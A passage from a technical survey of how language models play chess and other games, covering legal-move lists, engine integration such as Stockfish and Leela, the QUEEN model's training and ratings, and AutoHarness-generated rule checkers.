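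A FEN record contains all the information needed to determine every legal move. Illegal moves in this setting therefore came either from errors in working out the legal moves from the record or from gaps in the model's knowledge of the rules.

Grok scored 36.7% over 30 games, which means it lost eight more games than it won. With the list available, it had lost only one of 52 games, so most of these losses were probably forfeits. o4-mini scored 86.7%, which means it won 22 more games than it lost and lost at most four. Its 8.3-point drop could be due to chance.

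The most likely explanation for the contrast is that o4-mini could work out the legal moves from the FEN record and Grok often couldn't. A list of legal moves helps a model that can't derive them far more than one that can. Other models also differ in this ability. *ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025), a testbed in which language models play one another, gave models a position and a square and asked them to name the piece there and list all its legal moves. OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, both reasoning models, were close to perfect. But in full games, *ChessArena* supplied the legal moves to the vast majority of its models, because they could not play effectively without them.

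Very different error rates could explain Grok's forfeits. If it forfeited eight of 30 games that would otherwise have lasted 100 moves, it failed to find a legal move about once in 320 turns. For that to happen, about 15% of its attempted moves must have been illegal if its three attempts per turn were independent, but only 0.3% if it repeated the same mistake every time. Repetition is plausible because the rejection message returns a position the model already had and doesn't explain why the move was illegal.

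Playing strength is separate from legality. In an informal test, *Personal evaluation of LLMs, through chess*, o4-mini played close to perfectly for 15 moves and had the better position against a player rated 2100 on Lichess, but then it hallucinated and the game ended.

Some models choose illegal moves even when they have a list of the legal ones. Kolasani and colleagues saw models request the legal moves, receive them and then choose a move that was not on the list. Several of Liu and colleagues' models did so on more than 5% of moves. Such a model already has the legal moves and doesn't need to work them out, so its error is a failure to copy one from its context.

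### Adding the past moves

Kolasani and colleagues left out the past moves by default because chess engines can choose a move from the position alone, and because in early trials including the history made prompts longer and some models worse at following instructions.

Adding the history barely changed o4-mini's score but greatly improved its play. Its blunder rate fell from 11.2% of moves to 1.6%, and Grok's fell from 9.1% to 3.5%. A blunder here is a move that lowers the player's chance of winning, estimated from Stockfish's evaluation, by at least 30 percentage points. Blunder rates are averaged over all the moves in the games, so luck affects them less than it affects a score based on 30 results. They can fall without the score rising, because a random opponent rarely exploits a blunder.

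The board tool already shows where the pieces are, so it is unclear why the history should help. The past moves may help the model continue an earlier plan, or they may let it work out the position when it moves without requesting the board. The second explanation fits the results from the setting where the prompt always included the board and legal moves. Adding the history in that setting changed Grok's score from 71.7% to 66.7% and o4-mini's from 96.7% to 95.0%, both well within the sampling error. Blunder rates for that setting would be a better test, because o4-mini's score had almost no room to rise.

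The move history shows how often a position has occurred, which neither the board nor a list of legal moves can show. How much this matters depends on the opponent. A random player seldom moves a piece back and forth, and in the default games against it, neither Grok 3 Mini (low) nor o4-mini (low) had a draw by fivefold repetition. When language models played each other in ChessArena, such draws were frequent until Liu and colleagues added the latest ten moves to the prompt. Ten single moves are enough to show the same position three times, since the earlier example with the knights took only eight.

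### Playing from the move list alone

Some of the strongest early chess by language models came from a prompt with no board and no list of legal moves. Carlini (2023) reported in *Playing chess with large language models* that OpenAI's newly released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was good at chess, although nobody had designed it to play. Until then, good chess programs had needed an explicit representation of the board and pieces.

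A year later the blogger Dynomight tested a range of language models against Stockfish. According to Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024), most did as badly as expected, but gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played competitively against Stockfish at the engine's lower settings. It is a completion model, which continues whatever text it receives, and the natural continuation of a game record in PGN is the next move. Chat models receive the record as a message and have to reply to it.

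*OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now* (Willison, 2024) summarises Dynomight's follow-up, which got much better play out of GPT-4o, a chat model, partly by including three examples of a game record with the expected answer. It also had the model repeat all the past moves before giving the next one, so that the new move directly followed the record, as in a PGN file. Neither change gave GPT-4o new information about the position. Willison also points out that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on games in PGN.

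The post *fine tuning is not sufficient for capability elicitation* isolates the effect of format more cleanly. It describes fine-tuning gpt-3.5-turbo on chess with the past moves either in a single block or alternating between user and assistant messages. The model played much better with the single block. Both formats contained the full game state, so the difference lay in how well the model could use it.

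Kolasani and colleagues are sceptical of such findings, which often come from a few models under idealised prompts. Liu and colleagues attribute the PGN results to memorised patterns. That would fit Toshniwal and colleagues' network, which answered more reliably about moves that players had made than about randomly chosen pieces. But memorised openings can't fully explain a model that keeps finding good legal moves deep into a new game.

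Newer models depend less on the format. In ChessArena's blindfold mode, the model receives only the past moves, as a long conversation, and has to reconstruct the board. The o3 model, ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking, GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet still played competently. Most models did best when the prompt showed the position and allowed them to reason.

### Whether illegal moves still decide games

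In LLM Chess's main comparison, illegal moves and unreadable replies ended 71.9% of games played by models without special training in reasoning and 24.4% of games played by reasoning models. These averages cover 44 models and exclude another 35 that lost every game this way. Format errors, meaning replies without a usable action, made up 62.1% of the mistakes that Kolasani and colleagues counted, and illegal moves made up the other 37.9%.

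A second model can correct the format of another model's replies. DeepSeek-R1, playing alone, scored 32.3%. Kolasani and colleagues then combined its suggestions with those of two copies of GPT-4.1 mini, and had another model from the GPT-4.1 family write the final reply. The score rose to 62.9%, and no game ended early. The same arrangement raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 41.9% to 78.9%. GPT-4.1 mini rarely won even against random moves, so the improvement came mostly from turning the stronger model's suggestions into valid replies.

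The best models of 2025 no longer needed this help. In the larger samples, the eight highest-scoring entries, from o3 down to o4-mini (low), lost no games to illegal moves or unreadable replies. The random opponent had become too easy for the strongest models, so Kolasani and colleagues added games against Dragon, a chess engine with adjustable strength. According to the project's live *LLM Chess Leaderboard*, illegal moves and wrong actions decided many games in 2024, and reasoning models mastered the procedure in 2025.

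Since then, the gap in playing strength between the leading models has widened. The leaderboard uses Elo ratings, in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts the score between them. The best model in the paper's engine games, o3 at low effort, was rated about 758. According to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro took the lead in April 2026 with 1,511, ahead of GPT-5 at medium effort with 1,087. That gap predicts that Gemini would score about 92% against GPT-5. Another chess leaderboard, with a different set-up, rated Gemini 3.1 Pro at 1,874.

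There is little evidence on models from the second half of 2026. Chess Arena, an open server unconnected with Liu and colleagues' testbed, lets anyone enter a model and sends every player the board and the legal moves. In September 2026 it had between one and six games for each model. Its rates imply that four Claude models, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1, together attempted two illegal moves in about 340. DeepSeek V4 Flash attempted five in a single game of about 22 moves, which it lost, though not by forfeit. When leading models have a list of legal moves and a chance to try again, illegal moves now rarely decide games between them. Grok's 26.7-point fall is a reason not to assume the same would hold without the list.

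## Chess: attaching an engine

A harness that shows the board and lists the legal moves still leaves the model to choose a move, but a chess engine can make that choice too. Stockfish searches many continuations and scores the resulting positions. Leela Chess Zero (Leela, or Lc0) has a neural network that finds strong moves even without search. Developers connect such engines to language models in three ways.

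| What the engine does | What the model still does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the move, which the model relays | Sends the position, copies the answer and explains it | The model sends the wrong position, misreads the result or invents reasons |
| Proposes or scores candidate moves | Chooses between them | The model picks a bad candidate, or always takes the top one |
| Passes its internal representation of the position to the model | Turns the representation into a move and an explanation | The model misreads the representation, or gives reasons that don't match it |

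Planning programs can play the same roles in planning problems.

If the model only relays the engine's moves, its playing strength comes from the engine. Harini, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1 access to Leela but left out its puzzle-solving score because a system that forwards Leela's first choice at every step would solve nearly all the puzzles without any reasoning of its own.

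The model can still make mistakes when exchanging information with the engine. If it writes the FEN record itself and gets a piece wrong, the engine returns a good move for a different position. Harini and colleagues' harness tracks the board, so their model only has to make moves through one tool and request Leela's assessment of the resulting position through another.

### Choosing between the engine's candidates

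A shortlist from an engine doesn't help much if the model can't judge which moves are better. In *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (2026), models played 20 games each against a weakened Stockfish, choosing from two to four shuffled moves sampled from Stockfish's top 20. Against an opponent rated 1320, a player that chose at random finished with an average evaluation of −984, close to the minimum of −1,000. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B averaged −991 and DeepSeek V3.2 averaged −820. Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed nearly even against a much stronger opponent, rated 2200, with an average of −8.

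If the engine also shows its scores, picking the strongest move takes no chess skill. The model's choice matters more when the task is, for example, to predict which move a human player of a given rating would make. In Harini and colleagues' version of this task, GPT-5.1 (called GPT-5 in some of their tables) matched the human's move 28% of the time alone and 45% with Leela's scores. Stockfish's first choice matched 39% of the time, and Maia, a network trained on human games, matched 52%.

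### General models that call Stockfish

In *Hallucinations on the Board*, Hebbar, Oh and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest measurements of general models using Stockfish. They gave models a position in FEN and a move, and asked for an explanation suited to a club player. In half the runs, the models could call tools that listed legal moves, found attacked squares, played out variations and returned Stockfish's evaluations. A judge model with similar tools then split each explanation into small claims and checked them.

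| Model, without tools → with tools | False claims (%) | Detecting bad moves (F1) | Expert ideas covered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0 → 9.2 | 12.5 → 97.6 | 44.6 → 44.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8 → 13.4 | 22.2 → 93.0 | 45.3 → 58.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.0 → 6.7 | 25.4 → 64.7 | 58.2 → 48.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.7 → 14.6 | 23.9 → 83.9 | 30.1 → 53.2 |

The F1 score, out of 100, combines the share of criticised moves that were bad with the share of bad moves that the model criticised. Because Stockfish also determined which moves counted as bad, the large gains show that models can relay its evaluations accurately, not that they have become better at evaluating moves themselves.

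Gemini scored lower with tools because, on 29.8% of positions, it used up its allowance of tool calls and wrote nothing. All 19 bad moves it missed were in those positions.

Tools helped less with the content of the explanations. The remaining errors were mostly about tactics, such as whether a threat works or whether the opponent has a defence. Every model still covered less than 60% of the ideas that human experts had mentioned. An engine gives the best move and how much better it is than the alternatives, but not the facts a reader needs to understand why.

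The reported error rates are probably too low. Strong amateur players who checked a sample agreed with 83–94% of the rejections made by the judge, GPT-5.4, but with only 14–57% of its acceptances. However, the judge also rejected some valid claims because it misread correct output from its tools.

### How QUEEN reads a position

Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, give a language model access to the internal calculations of the engine's neural network instead of the engine's verdict. Their system, QUEEN, has about four billion parameters. It writes an analysis of a position, followed by a recommended move and a predicted continuation.

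QUEEN joins an existing Leela network, which has 15 layers and 240 million parameters, to SmolLM3-3B, a small general-purpose language model with 36 layers and little or no training in chess. Leela reads the FEN record and represents each of the 64 squares as a list of 1,024 numbers, which it revises from layer to layer. QUEEN uses these lists from every stage of the network. Training never changes Leela's weights.

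The connection between the two is called cross-attention. New blocks between the language model's layers compute a query for each token of text, and a key and a value for each square of the board. The better a square's key matches the query, the more weight its value gets. The block then adds the weighted average of the values to the token's representation h:

h ← h + tanh(α) · softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

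Here Q holds the queries from the language model, K and V hold the keys and values from Leela, and d is the length of a key. The number α starts at zero, so a new block has no effect until training changes α. There are 16 blocks, with about 470 million parameters in total. Leela's k-th stage feeds into the language model just before layer 2k, so the language model can use both early and late stages of Leela's processing.

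QUEEN receives only a FEN record and a short instruction, so it can't detect repeated positions. The general models that Bhaskar and colleagues compared it with also received the FEN records of earlier positions.

### Four stages of board questions

The language model can't interpret Leela's numbers without training. Bhaskar and colleagues taught it in four stages of increasing difficulty, using questions that a program can generate and answer.

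| Stage | Example | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The current board | Which pieces are on the g-file? | 99.97% |
| 2. Possible moves on the current board | Which pieces can give check? | 98.97% |
| 3. The board after one to eight further moves | After the white bishop goes to h4, which pieces are on the fourth row? | 99.97% |
| 4. Possible moves on that later board | After the white pawn goes from e3 to e4, which pieces attack or defend d5? | 96.07% |

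Only the cross-attention blocks and a set of new tokens for squares and pieces changed during these stages. The later stages test state tracking, because Leela processes only the starting position and the language model has to work out the effect of the moves. In stage 4, the language model still got about one question in 25 wrong.

### The search-and-distil loop

The model could now answer questions about a board, but it had never seen a full analysis. Bhaskar and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Sol write analyses of 15,000 positions, at a cost of about $650, and kept the 8,602 whose recommended move was legal and reasonably good. Training on these produced a first version, PAWN-1. Seven rounds of the following procedure turned it into QUEEN:

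1. The current version analyses a position and names three promising moves. If Stockfish considers all three to be mistakes, its own best move replaces the worst of them.
2. The model analyses each of the three resulting positions. If one of these analyses recommends a mistake, the procedure restarts from that position, up to five times. A mistake here is a move that lowers the expected win rate by at least 10 percentage points.
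3. A fixed rule selects the move that leaves the opponent with the lowest evaluation. Another language model, Qwen3.8-27B, then merges the three analyses into a single analysis of the original position.
4. Stockfish compares the new line of play with the model's original one at the first move where they differ. The new analysis is discarded if its move is no improvement.
5. The model trains on the analyses that remain, between 150,000 and 285,000 per round.

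The rule in step 3 is V(s) = max −V(s′), where s is the original position, s′ ranges over the positions after the candidate moves, and V is the evaluation for the player to move. Game programs have long used this rule to look one move further ahead. Here it produces an improved text, which the model learns to write directly. QUEEN therefore doesn't need search or Stockfish when it plays, although Stockfish corrected its training at several points.

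### Ratings

| System | Estimated rating |
|---|---|
| Leela network alone | 2987 |
| Median human Grandmaster on Lichess | 2730 |
| QUEEN | 2697 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 2071 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 1822 |
| PAWN-1 | 1782 |

Over the seven rounds, QUEEN's rating went from 1782 to 2024, 2187, 2346, 2539, 2434, 2559 and 2697. Each rating comes from 32 games, four against each of eight engines rated between 1978 and 2865. If none of the games were drawn, the 95% margin would be about 160 points either way. The drop in the fifth round could therefore be chance, but the total gain of 915 points is too large to be explained that way.

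Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo Once Its Chess Engine Is Removed* (2026) notes that QUEEN played no humans and that Leela networks anchor the rating scale. The report also criticizes the comparison of QUEEN, which contains an engine network, with models that have no engine. QUEEN's lead over GPT-5.6-Sol reflects the strength of the combined system, so it doesn't show that a small language model has become better at chess than a large one.

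### What happened when Leela was removed

Bhaskar and colleagues trained another version of QUEEN in which a text list of the pieces and their squares replaced Leela and the cross-attention blocks. This version was trained on the same board questions and the same GPT-5.6-Sol analyses, but it didn't go through any of the seven rounds of search and distillation. Novaknown misdescribes this experiment when it says that removing the engine lowers QUEEN's rating by 2,183 points, from 2697 to 514, because the experiment didn't remove Leela from the finished QUEEN.

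The right comparison is therefore with PAWN-1, which had reached the same point in training and was rated 1782. Nobody has reported how far the version without Leela would have improved over seven rounds.

The rating of 514 is also weak evidence of playing strength. It appears to be the value the rating method gives any player that loses all 32 games, since an unrelated model with the same record has exactly the same rating. Losing every game shows only that a player is weak compared with its opponents. By the Elo formula, even a player rated 1500 would lose all 32 games about 55% of the time if there were no draws.

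A puzzle test gives better evidence. PAWN-1's first move avoided a mistake in 73.9% of 1,000 tactical puzzles, compared with 9.7% for the version without Leela. The text list contained the same information as the FEN record, so missing state can't explain the difference, and Leela contributed its processing of the position. But the experiment's description doesn't specify which weights were trained on the board questions once the cross-attention blocks were removed, so the text version could have been at a disadvantage.

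A second version kept Leela but skipped the board questions. It also rated 514, and its first move avoided a mistake in only 1.3% of the puzzles. Leela's network didn't help because the language model hadn't learned to read it.

GPT-5.6-Sol's analyses were less essential. When Bhaskar and colleagues replaced them with template sentences built from Stockfish's older, hand-written evaluation features, the model started at 2115 and reached 2497 after three rounds, compared with QUEEN's 2346 after the same number.

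### Why the combination is weaker than the engine

With a 290-point lead, Leela would be expected to score about 84% against QUEEN. So QUEEN plays worse than one of its own components, even though it writes out long variations before it recommends a move. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute the gap to "verbalization debt", Harini and colleagues' term for the difficulty of expressing the engine's knowledge in language.

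Harini and colleagues measured such a loss by training the same 14-billion-parameter model in two ways. One version received Leela's top moves and their evaluations as text. The other, LLAMIA, also received 32 vectors computed from Leela's internal state. The two versions differed most in predicting how interesting human players find a puzzle. The correlation with the players' votes was 0.08 for the text version and 0.52 for LLAMIA. The text version adopted Leela's top move in 62–76% of cases, whatever the task. LLAMIA more often tried alternative moves or overruled Leela when the task called for it.

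The text was only a short summary, and a fuller one that covered every legal move might have closed some of the gap, so this result doesn't prove that language can't convey the information.

QUEEN's puzzle results also suggest a weakness in continuing a line after a good first move. Its first move avoided a mistake in 91.6% of the tactical puzzles, compared with 82.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For the whole expected continuation, the figures were 68.8% and 66.9%. So when the first move was sound, QUEEN got through the rest of the line without a mistake about 75% of the time and Gemini about 81%. Part of the difference may be that QUEEN found good first moves in harder puzzles. But the results would also fit if Leela helps most with the position it is given, while the language model has to keep track of the later ones.

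### Whether the explanations give the real reasons

An explanation of a move is correct if its claims about the board are true, and faithful if it describes what led to the move. A language model that relays Stockfish's choice receives a move, a score and a line of play, but not the millions of positions Stockfish searched to produce them. Any reasons the model gives are therefore its own reconstruction, which can be correct without being faithful. Hebbar and colleagues' checks test only correctness.

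Even without an engine, the text a model writes before its answer can have little to do with that answer. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) describes a model trained to find the best move. It wrote about moving its king and activating its rooks, then answered with b2b3, a move it had not mentioned.

Bhaskar and colleagues wanted to rule out that QUEEN copies Leela's move and adds a justification afterwards. They collected 1,000 positions with at least five nearly equal moves, and QUEEN's move differed from Leela's in 53.8% of them. This shows that QUEEN isn't an exact copy, but an imperfect copy would also differ often when several moves are about equally good. The result also doesn't rule out justification after the fact, because a model can generate a justification for its own move just as easily as for Leela's.

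The training procedure gives a reason for doubt. In each round, the numerical evaluations determined the best move before Qwen3.8-27B wrote the merged analysis. The model was instructed, "Do not override this arithmetic rule using the prose". QUEEN thus learned from texts written to justify a move that was already fixed, although the reasons weren't arbitrary, since they came from analyses of the resulting positions.

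Harini and colleagues found that LLAMIA's performance fell as they replaced more of its 32 vectors with vectors from unrelated positions. The engine's state therefore affects the output, but this doesn't show that the explanations describe that state accurately. A more direct test would be to edit QUEEN's analysis partway through so that it favours another move. If the recommendation stayed the same, that would mean the written reasons don't produce the move.

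### Explanation as the useful skill

One reply is that nobody needs a language model to find good chess moves, because engines already do that, but engines can't explain the moves. Novaknown criticizes the headline rating but calls it a real result that a language model learned to put an engine's judgment into words. A learner may also care more about whether an explanation is true and helpful than about whether it matches the computation inside Leela.

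There is some evidence that good commentary takes more than rephrasing an engine's numbers. Harini and colleagues filled a fixed template with Leela's evaluations and best lines, and a judge model scored the commentary at 0.31 out of 1. The score rose to 0.39 when GPT-5 rewrote the template, and to 0.55 when GPT-5 could query Leela itself. LLAMIA scored 0.75, but it had been trained on the same kind of score. In a separate study, 12 skilled players preferred LLAMIA's commentary to that of the text version in 72% of their judgments.

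A playing rating doesn't measure how well a system explains chess, and QUEEN's explanations are less impressive than its moves. GPT-5.6-Sol rated how accurately each system used chess concepts such as forks and pins, on a scale from 1 to 5. It gave QUEEN 2.76, Gemini 3.1 Pro 3.30 and itself 3.61. Bhaskar and colleagues think that invented motifs can survive the merging step and pass into the next round of training.

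No human players checked these scores, and judge models can be poor at spotting false chess claims. Hebbar and colleagues tested a judge model on 451 commentaries in which at least half of the checkable claims were false, and it rated a third of them at least 4 out of 5 for relevance.

QUEEN's most natural competitor is a large general model that can call Leela or Stockfish. Bhaskar and colleagues tested the general models only without an engine, so we don't yet know whether reading an engine's internal state produces better explanations than querying the engine.

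## Rule checkers that the model writes for itself

Chess harnesses can list the legal moves or call an engine because people have already programmed the rules of chess, but many other games and procedures have no such program. In *AutoHarness*, Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) had a language model write its own rule checker. They were motivated by a chess contest on the data-science site Kaggle, where illegal moves caused 78% of the losses of Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's smaller models.

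The researchers, all at Google DeepMind, saw drawbacks in the usual remedies. Training a model further on one game is slow and expensive, and can make it worse at other tasks. Writing a harness by hand is laborious and has to be redone for every new game.

### Two functions and a tree of versions

AutoHarness asks Flash to write two functions in Python:

- `propose_action(board)` returns a random legal move.
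- `is_legal_action(board, action)` returns true if a given move is legal and false if it isn't.

The `board` argument is the text that the game shows to a player. Flash improves the functions in rounds:

1. The current code plays ten copies of the game in parallel, for up to 1,000 steps. A run stops when the code crashes or makes an illegal move, which the game's own software detects.
2. A component called the critic receives up to five of the failed steps and combines their error messages.
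3. Flash receives the code, the errors and a description of the game, and writes a new version. If `is_legal_action` accepted the illegal move, Flash revises both functions. If it rejected the move, Flash revises only `propose_action`.
4. The search ends when all the moves are legal or time runs out.

A revision can make the code worse, so the search keeps every version in a tree, each attached to the version it came from. Before each round, it chooses which version to revise. Always choosing the best one could leave the search stuck on code with a flaw that Flash can't fix, while choosing at random would waste many rounds on bad code.

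Thompson sampling is a compromise between the two. The search gives each version a probability distribution that represents how promising it is, draws a random number from each distribution, and revises the version with the highest number. In REx, the 2024 code-repair method that AutoHarness follows, a version with score h that has already had N unsuccessful revisions gets the distribution

Beta(1 + C·h, 1 + C·(1 − h) + N)

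The mean of each version's distribution is (1 + C·h)/(2 + C + N), where N is the number of failed revisions of that version. In AutoHarness, h is the share of legal moves, and C, which sets how much that score counts, is 1. Suppose one version makes 90% legal moves but eight revisions of it have failed, while another makes 50% legal moves and has not been revised. The means are 0.17 and 0.50, so the search usually picks the second version, but it sometimes picks the first because the draws are random.

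The finished code can serve as a filter, a verifier or a complete policy. As a filter, it generates a set of legal moves for the model to rank. As a verifier, it checks the move that the model proposes, and if the move is illegal, the harness prompts the model again with a warning. As a complete policy, it picks every move without calling the model. Lou and colleagues mostly tested the verifier. In Snorkel AI's *Code World Models and AutoHarness for LLM Agents* (2026), the transcript of a talk, co-author Carter Wendelken explains that the verifier leaves the strategy to the model.

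### Results in text games

For their experiments, Lou and colleagues used all the one- and two-player games in TextArena, a collection of text games, except nine that involve free-form conversation. That left 145 games, but many are variants of one another, and only 55 are different games. The dice game Pig, for example, appears in 13 versions. Where a game's text listed the valid moves, they removed the list so that the code couldn't simply copy it.

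The generated code reached a 100% legal-move rate in all 145 games. In the 32 games that the researchers used for further comparisons, this took an average of 14.5 rounds. Chess took 64, the most of the 32. The number of rounds depends partly on luck. A harder chess variant took only 19, and the board game Breakthrough took two in its standard version but 136 on a small board.

Lou and colleagues then had Flash play games using the verifier. Over 16 two-player games, with 40 matches of each, it won 56.3% of matches against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, which won 38.2%. Against Flash without the verifier, it won 64.8%. In 16 one-player games, Flash with the verifier averaged a reward of 0.745 out of 1, compared with 0.707 for Pro and 0.673 for Flash alone.

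| One-player game | Legal moves, Flash alone → with verifier | Reward, Flash alone → with verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Peg Jump | 67.97% → 98.25% | 0.325 → 0.782 |
| Rush Hour | 82.17% → 97.24% | 0.688 → 1.000 |
| Fifteen Puzzle | 84.70% → 96.59% | 0.107 → 0.162 |
| Sokoban | 91.89% → 98.48% | 0.700 → 0.800 |
| Lights Out | 100% → 99.76% | 0.730 → 0.840 |
| Bandit | 99.76% → 99.77% | 0.398 → 0.208 |

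Peg Jump and Rush Hour account for two thirds of the average gain, and in both games Flash alone often broke the rules. In the Fifteen Puzzle, the verifier prevented most of the illegal moves, but Flash still rarely made much progress because it chose poorly among the legal ones. In Lights Out and Bandit, the verifier had almost nothing to correct, yet one reward rose by 0.11 and the other fell by 0.19, which shows how much chance can matter with 20 matches per game.

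In Peg Jump, Flash needed only one round to write code that always moved legally, but about a third of the moves it chose itself were illegal. Flash failed to apply the rules to the current position, which is a derivation failure. Ignorance of the rules can't easily explain the illegal moves, because Flash could state those rules as a program.

### Code that plays without the model

For the complete policy, Lou and colleagues changed the score so that the search also rewarded good play. An illegal move scored 0, and otherwise the score was 0.5 + 0.5r, where r is the game's reward. The search took 89.4 rounds on average, with a limit of 256.

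The Minesweeper policy, for example, starts near the centre of the board, then uses the displayed numbers to work out which cells must be safe. If no cell is certain to be safe, it estimates the risk of each and picks the least risky one. Flash wrote this whole strategy into the program before the game began.

The code policies averaged 0.870 over the 16 one-player games, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 averaged 0.844 at its high reasoning setting. But the policies outscored GPT-5.2 in only three games, scored lower in five and tied in eight. Their lead depends on Peg Jump, where the policy scored 1.000 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.429. Without that game, GPT-5.2 would be ahead by 0.872 to 0.861. GPT-5.2 also played each game only five times and had no earlier practice rounds to learn from its errors.

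The policies cost almost nothing to run once Flash had written them, whereas testing GPT-5.2 at two reasoning settings cost about $640. Google and OpenAI have since replaced the baseline models with much stronger ones. Without a checker, GPT-5.2 at high reasoning already made no illegal moves in 14 of the 16 games, so a checker had little to correct outside Peg Jump.

### What the 100% figure measures

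Lou and colleagues write that the harness prevents all illegal moves in the 145 games. That result comes from test runs in which the generated code produced the moves, with ten random seeds per game. When Flash proposed the moves and the code only checked them, the rate of legal moves stayed below 100% in seven of the 16 one-player games, with the lowest rate, 96.59%, in the Fifteen Puzzle. The researchers published no such rates for the two-player games, including chess.

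One possible explanation is the training procedure, which tests `is_legal_action` on moves from `propose_action` and stops once those moves are all legal. Training stopped after one round for Peg Jump and after three for Rush Hour and the Fifteen Puzzle, so the checkers had been tested on few illegal moves. Flash may make kinds of mistakes that the generated code never made. Alternatively, Flash may have run out of attempts before it found a move that the checker accepted.

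Even a low rate of illegal moves matters here because, according to Wendelken, the team switched off the games' allowance for retries, so an illegal move that got past the checker ended the match. If errors are independent, a player with a 96.59% legal-move rate has an even chance of making about 20 moves in a row without an illegal one. At Flash's unaided rate of 84.70%, that falls to about four moves.

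### Whether the checker can know about castling

A chess checker also needs the right information. TextArena's chess game keeps its position in python-chess, a chess library whose documentation lists castling rights and the en passant square as separate values. *How to use the chess library* (2025) notes that TextArena draws the text board from this record, and the board shows only the pieces. The game's software can therefore determine whether a player has lost the right to castle, but `is_legal_action` receives only a text and a move, without the stored castling rights.

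The text may contain past moves, depending on how the harness prepares it. TextArena's *Observation Wrapper* says that a basic observation contains the messages since the player's last turn. That should include the opponent's latest move, which is enough to judge an en passant capture but not castling. An optional component joins each new observation to all the previous ones, so a checker could search the whole game for moves by the king or rook. TextArena's example script uses this component, but Lou and colleagues don't say whether they did.

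Their result for "blind" chess hints that they did. In this variant, the player has only limited sight of the board, according to EnvCommons' *Chessenv*. Code that consistently finds legal moves there seems to need the move list, unless it sticks to moves that are nearly always possible.

### Only legal moves, or all of them

The current drawing of the board doesn't show whether the king has moved and come back, so a checker that receives only the drawing must give the same answer about castling in both cases. Refusing avoids the illegal moves that accepting would sometimes allow, but it also blocks legal castling.

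A checker is sound if every move it accepts is legal, and complete if it accepts every legal move. Without castling rights in the text, no checker can be both, though one that always rejects castling can still be sound.

The legal-move rate doesn't measure variety, so code that never castles can score 100% over any number of games. Leaving out castling never leaves the code without a legal move, because a king can castle only if the square it crosses is empty and not under attack, and the king could then step onto that square instead. A program that only moved a knight out and back until the game was drawn would also score 100%, though this is unlikely here because Flash's instructions asked for random legal moves.

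AutoHarness's feedback also pushes the checker towards rejecting moves. An illegal move ends the run and lowers the score, but the published revision rule does not cover legal moves that the checker wrongly rejects. Wendelken recalled in the talk that the feedback also covered whether the checker was correct each time, which might include wrong rejections. But the moves the checker sees in training come from `propose_action`, so if that function never proposes castling, training never tests whether the checker would allow it.

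In a real game, Flash would then propose castling and be wrongly warned that the move was illegal. This would weaken its play without affecting its legal-move rate. Nobody has reported whether the chess checker rejects legal moves in this way. The published excerpts of its code only convert square names, find the king and test whether a square is under attack, which any chess program needs to do. To find out, one could take positions from human games, in which castling is common, list the legal moves with python-chess and count how many the checker rejects.

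### Writing the whole game as a program

An earlier project by an overlapping team, *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues, 2025), used Gemini 2.5 Pro to turn a game's written rules into a full simulator, called a code world model. Wendelken describes AutoHarness's checker as a partial world model, because it predicts only whether a move is valid. The model has to write much more for a simulator, which must also list all the legal moves, compute the position after each one, determine what each player can observe, and detect the end of the game and its result.

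The model receives the rules and records of five games played at random. Each recorded step becomes a set of automatic tests of the simulator's predictions. Because the records include the legal moves at every step, the tests can show when the simulator omits a legal move or allows an illegal one. When tests fail, the model repairs the code with the same kind of tree search as in AutoHarness, but with C set to 5, which gives the score more weight.

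A search program, Monte Carlo tree search, then uses the simulator to choose moves without the language model. It simulates many games from the current position, records how well each move does and tries the promising ones more often. Lehrach and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations per move. Their agent played 100 matches as each side against Gemini 2.5 Pro, and against the same search program running on the game's true rules.

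| Game | Simulator's accuracy on new games | Wins over Gemini 2.5 Pro, moving first / second | Wins by forfeit | Wins over search with the true rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 100% | 5 / 0 (the rest drawn) | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 (all drawn) |
| Connect Four | 100% | 100 / 100 | 2 / 1 | 69 / 28 |
| Generalized tic-tac-toe | 100% | 89 / 93 | 0 / 0 | 88 / 37 |
| Generalized chess | 100% | 100 / 100 | 92 / 97 | 18 / 49 |
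| Backgammon | 99.93% | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 8 / 7 |

The simulator's agent's wins in Connect Four show that it played better than Gemini, which forfeited only three of 200 matches. In backgammon, Gemini forfeited all 200 by failing to produce a valid move in time, and the arena didn't tell players which moves were legal. The backgammon wins show that Gemini needed help finding legal moves, but not whether the simulator's agent is good at the game.

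The last column of the table suggests that it isn't. Lehrach and colleagues describe the two search programs as similarly good, but in backgammon theirs lost 185 of 200 matches to the one with the true rules. They don't explain the result. One possible cause is that the simulator got 0.07% of steps wrong.

The simulator for generalized chess, a game with newly invented rules, took 5.2 model calls on average, compared with 64 rounds for AutoHarness's chess code, even though Wendelken considers a full simulator harder to learn than a checker. It probably helped that a stronger model wrote the simulator and that the simulator worked with structured records of the game's state, while AutoHarness's code had to extract the position from text.

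Lou and colleagues argue that a full simulator takes needless work for complex games where a simple strategy would do, and that it makes no use of the language model's own strategic ability. Wendelken adds that tree search can be slow. But the simulator is more useful to keep, since any planning program can run on it.

### Games with hidden cards

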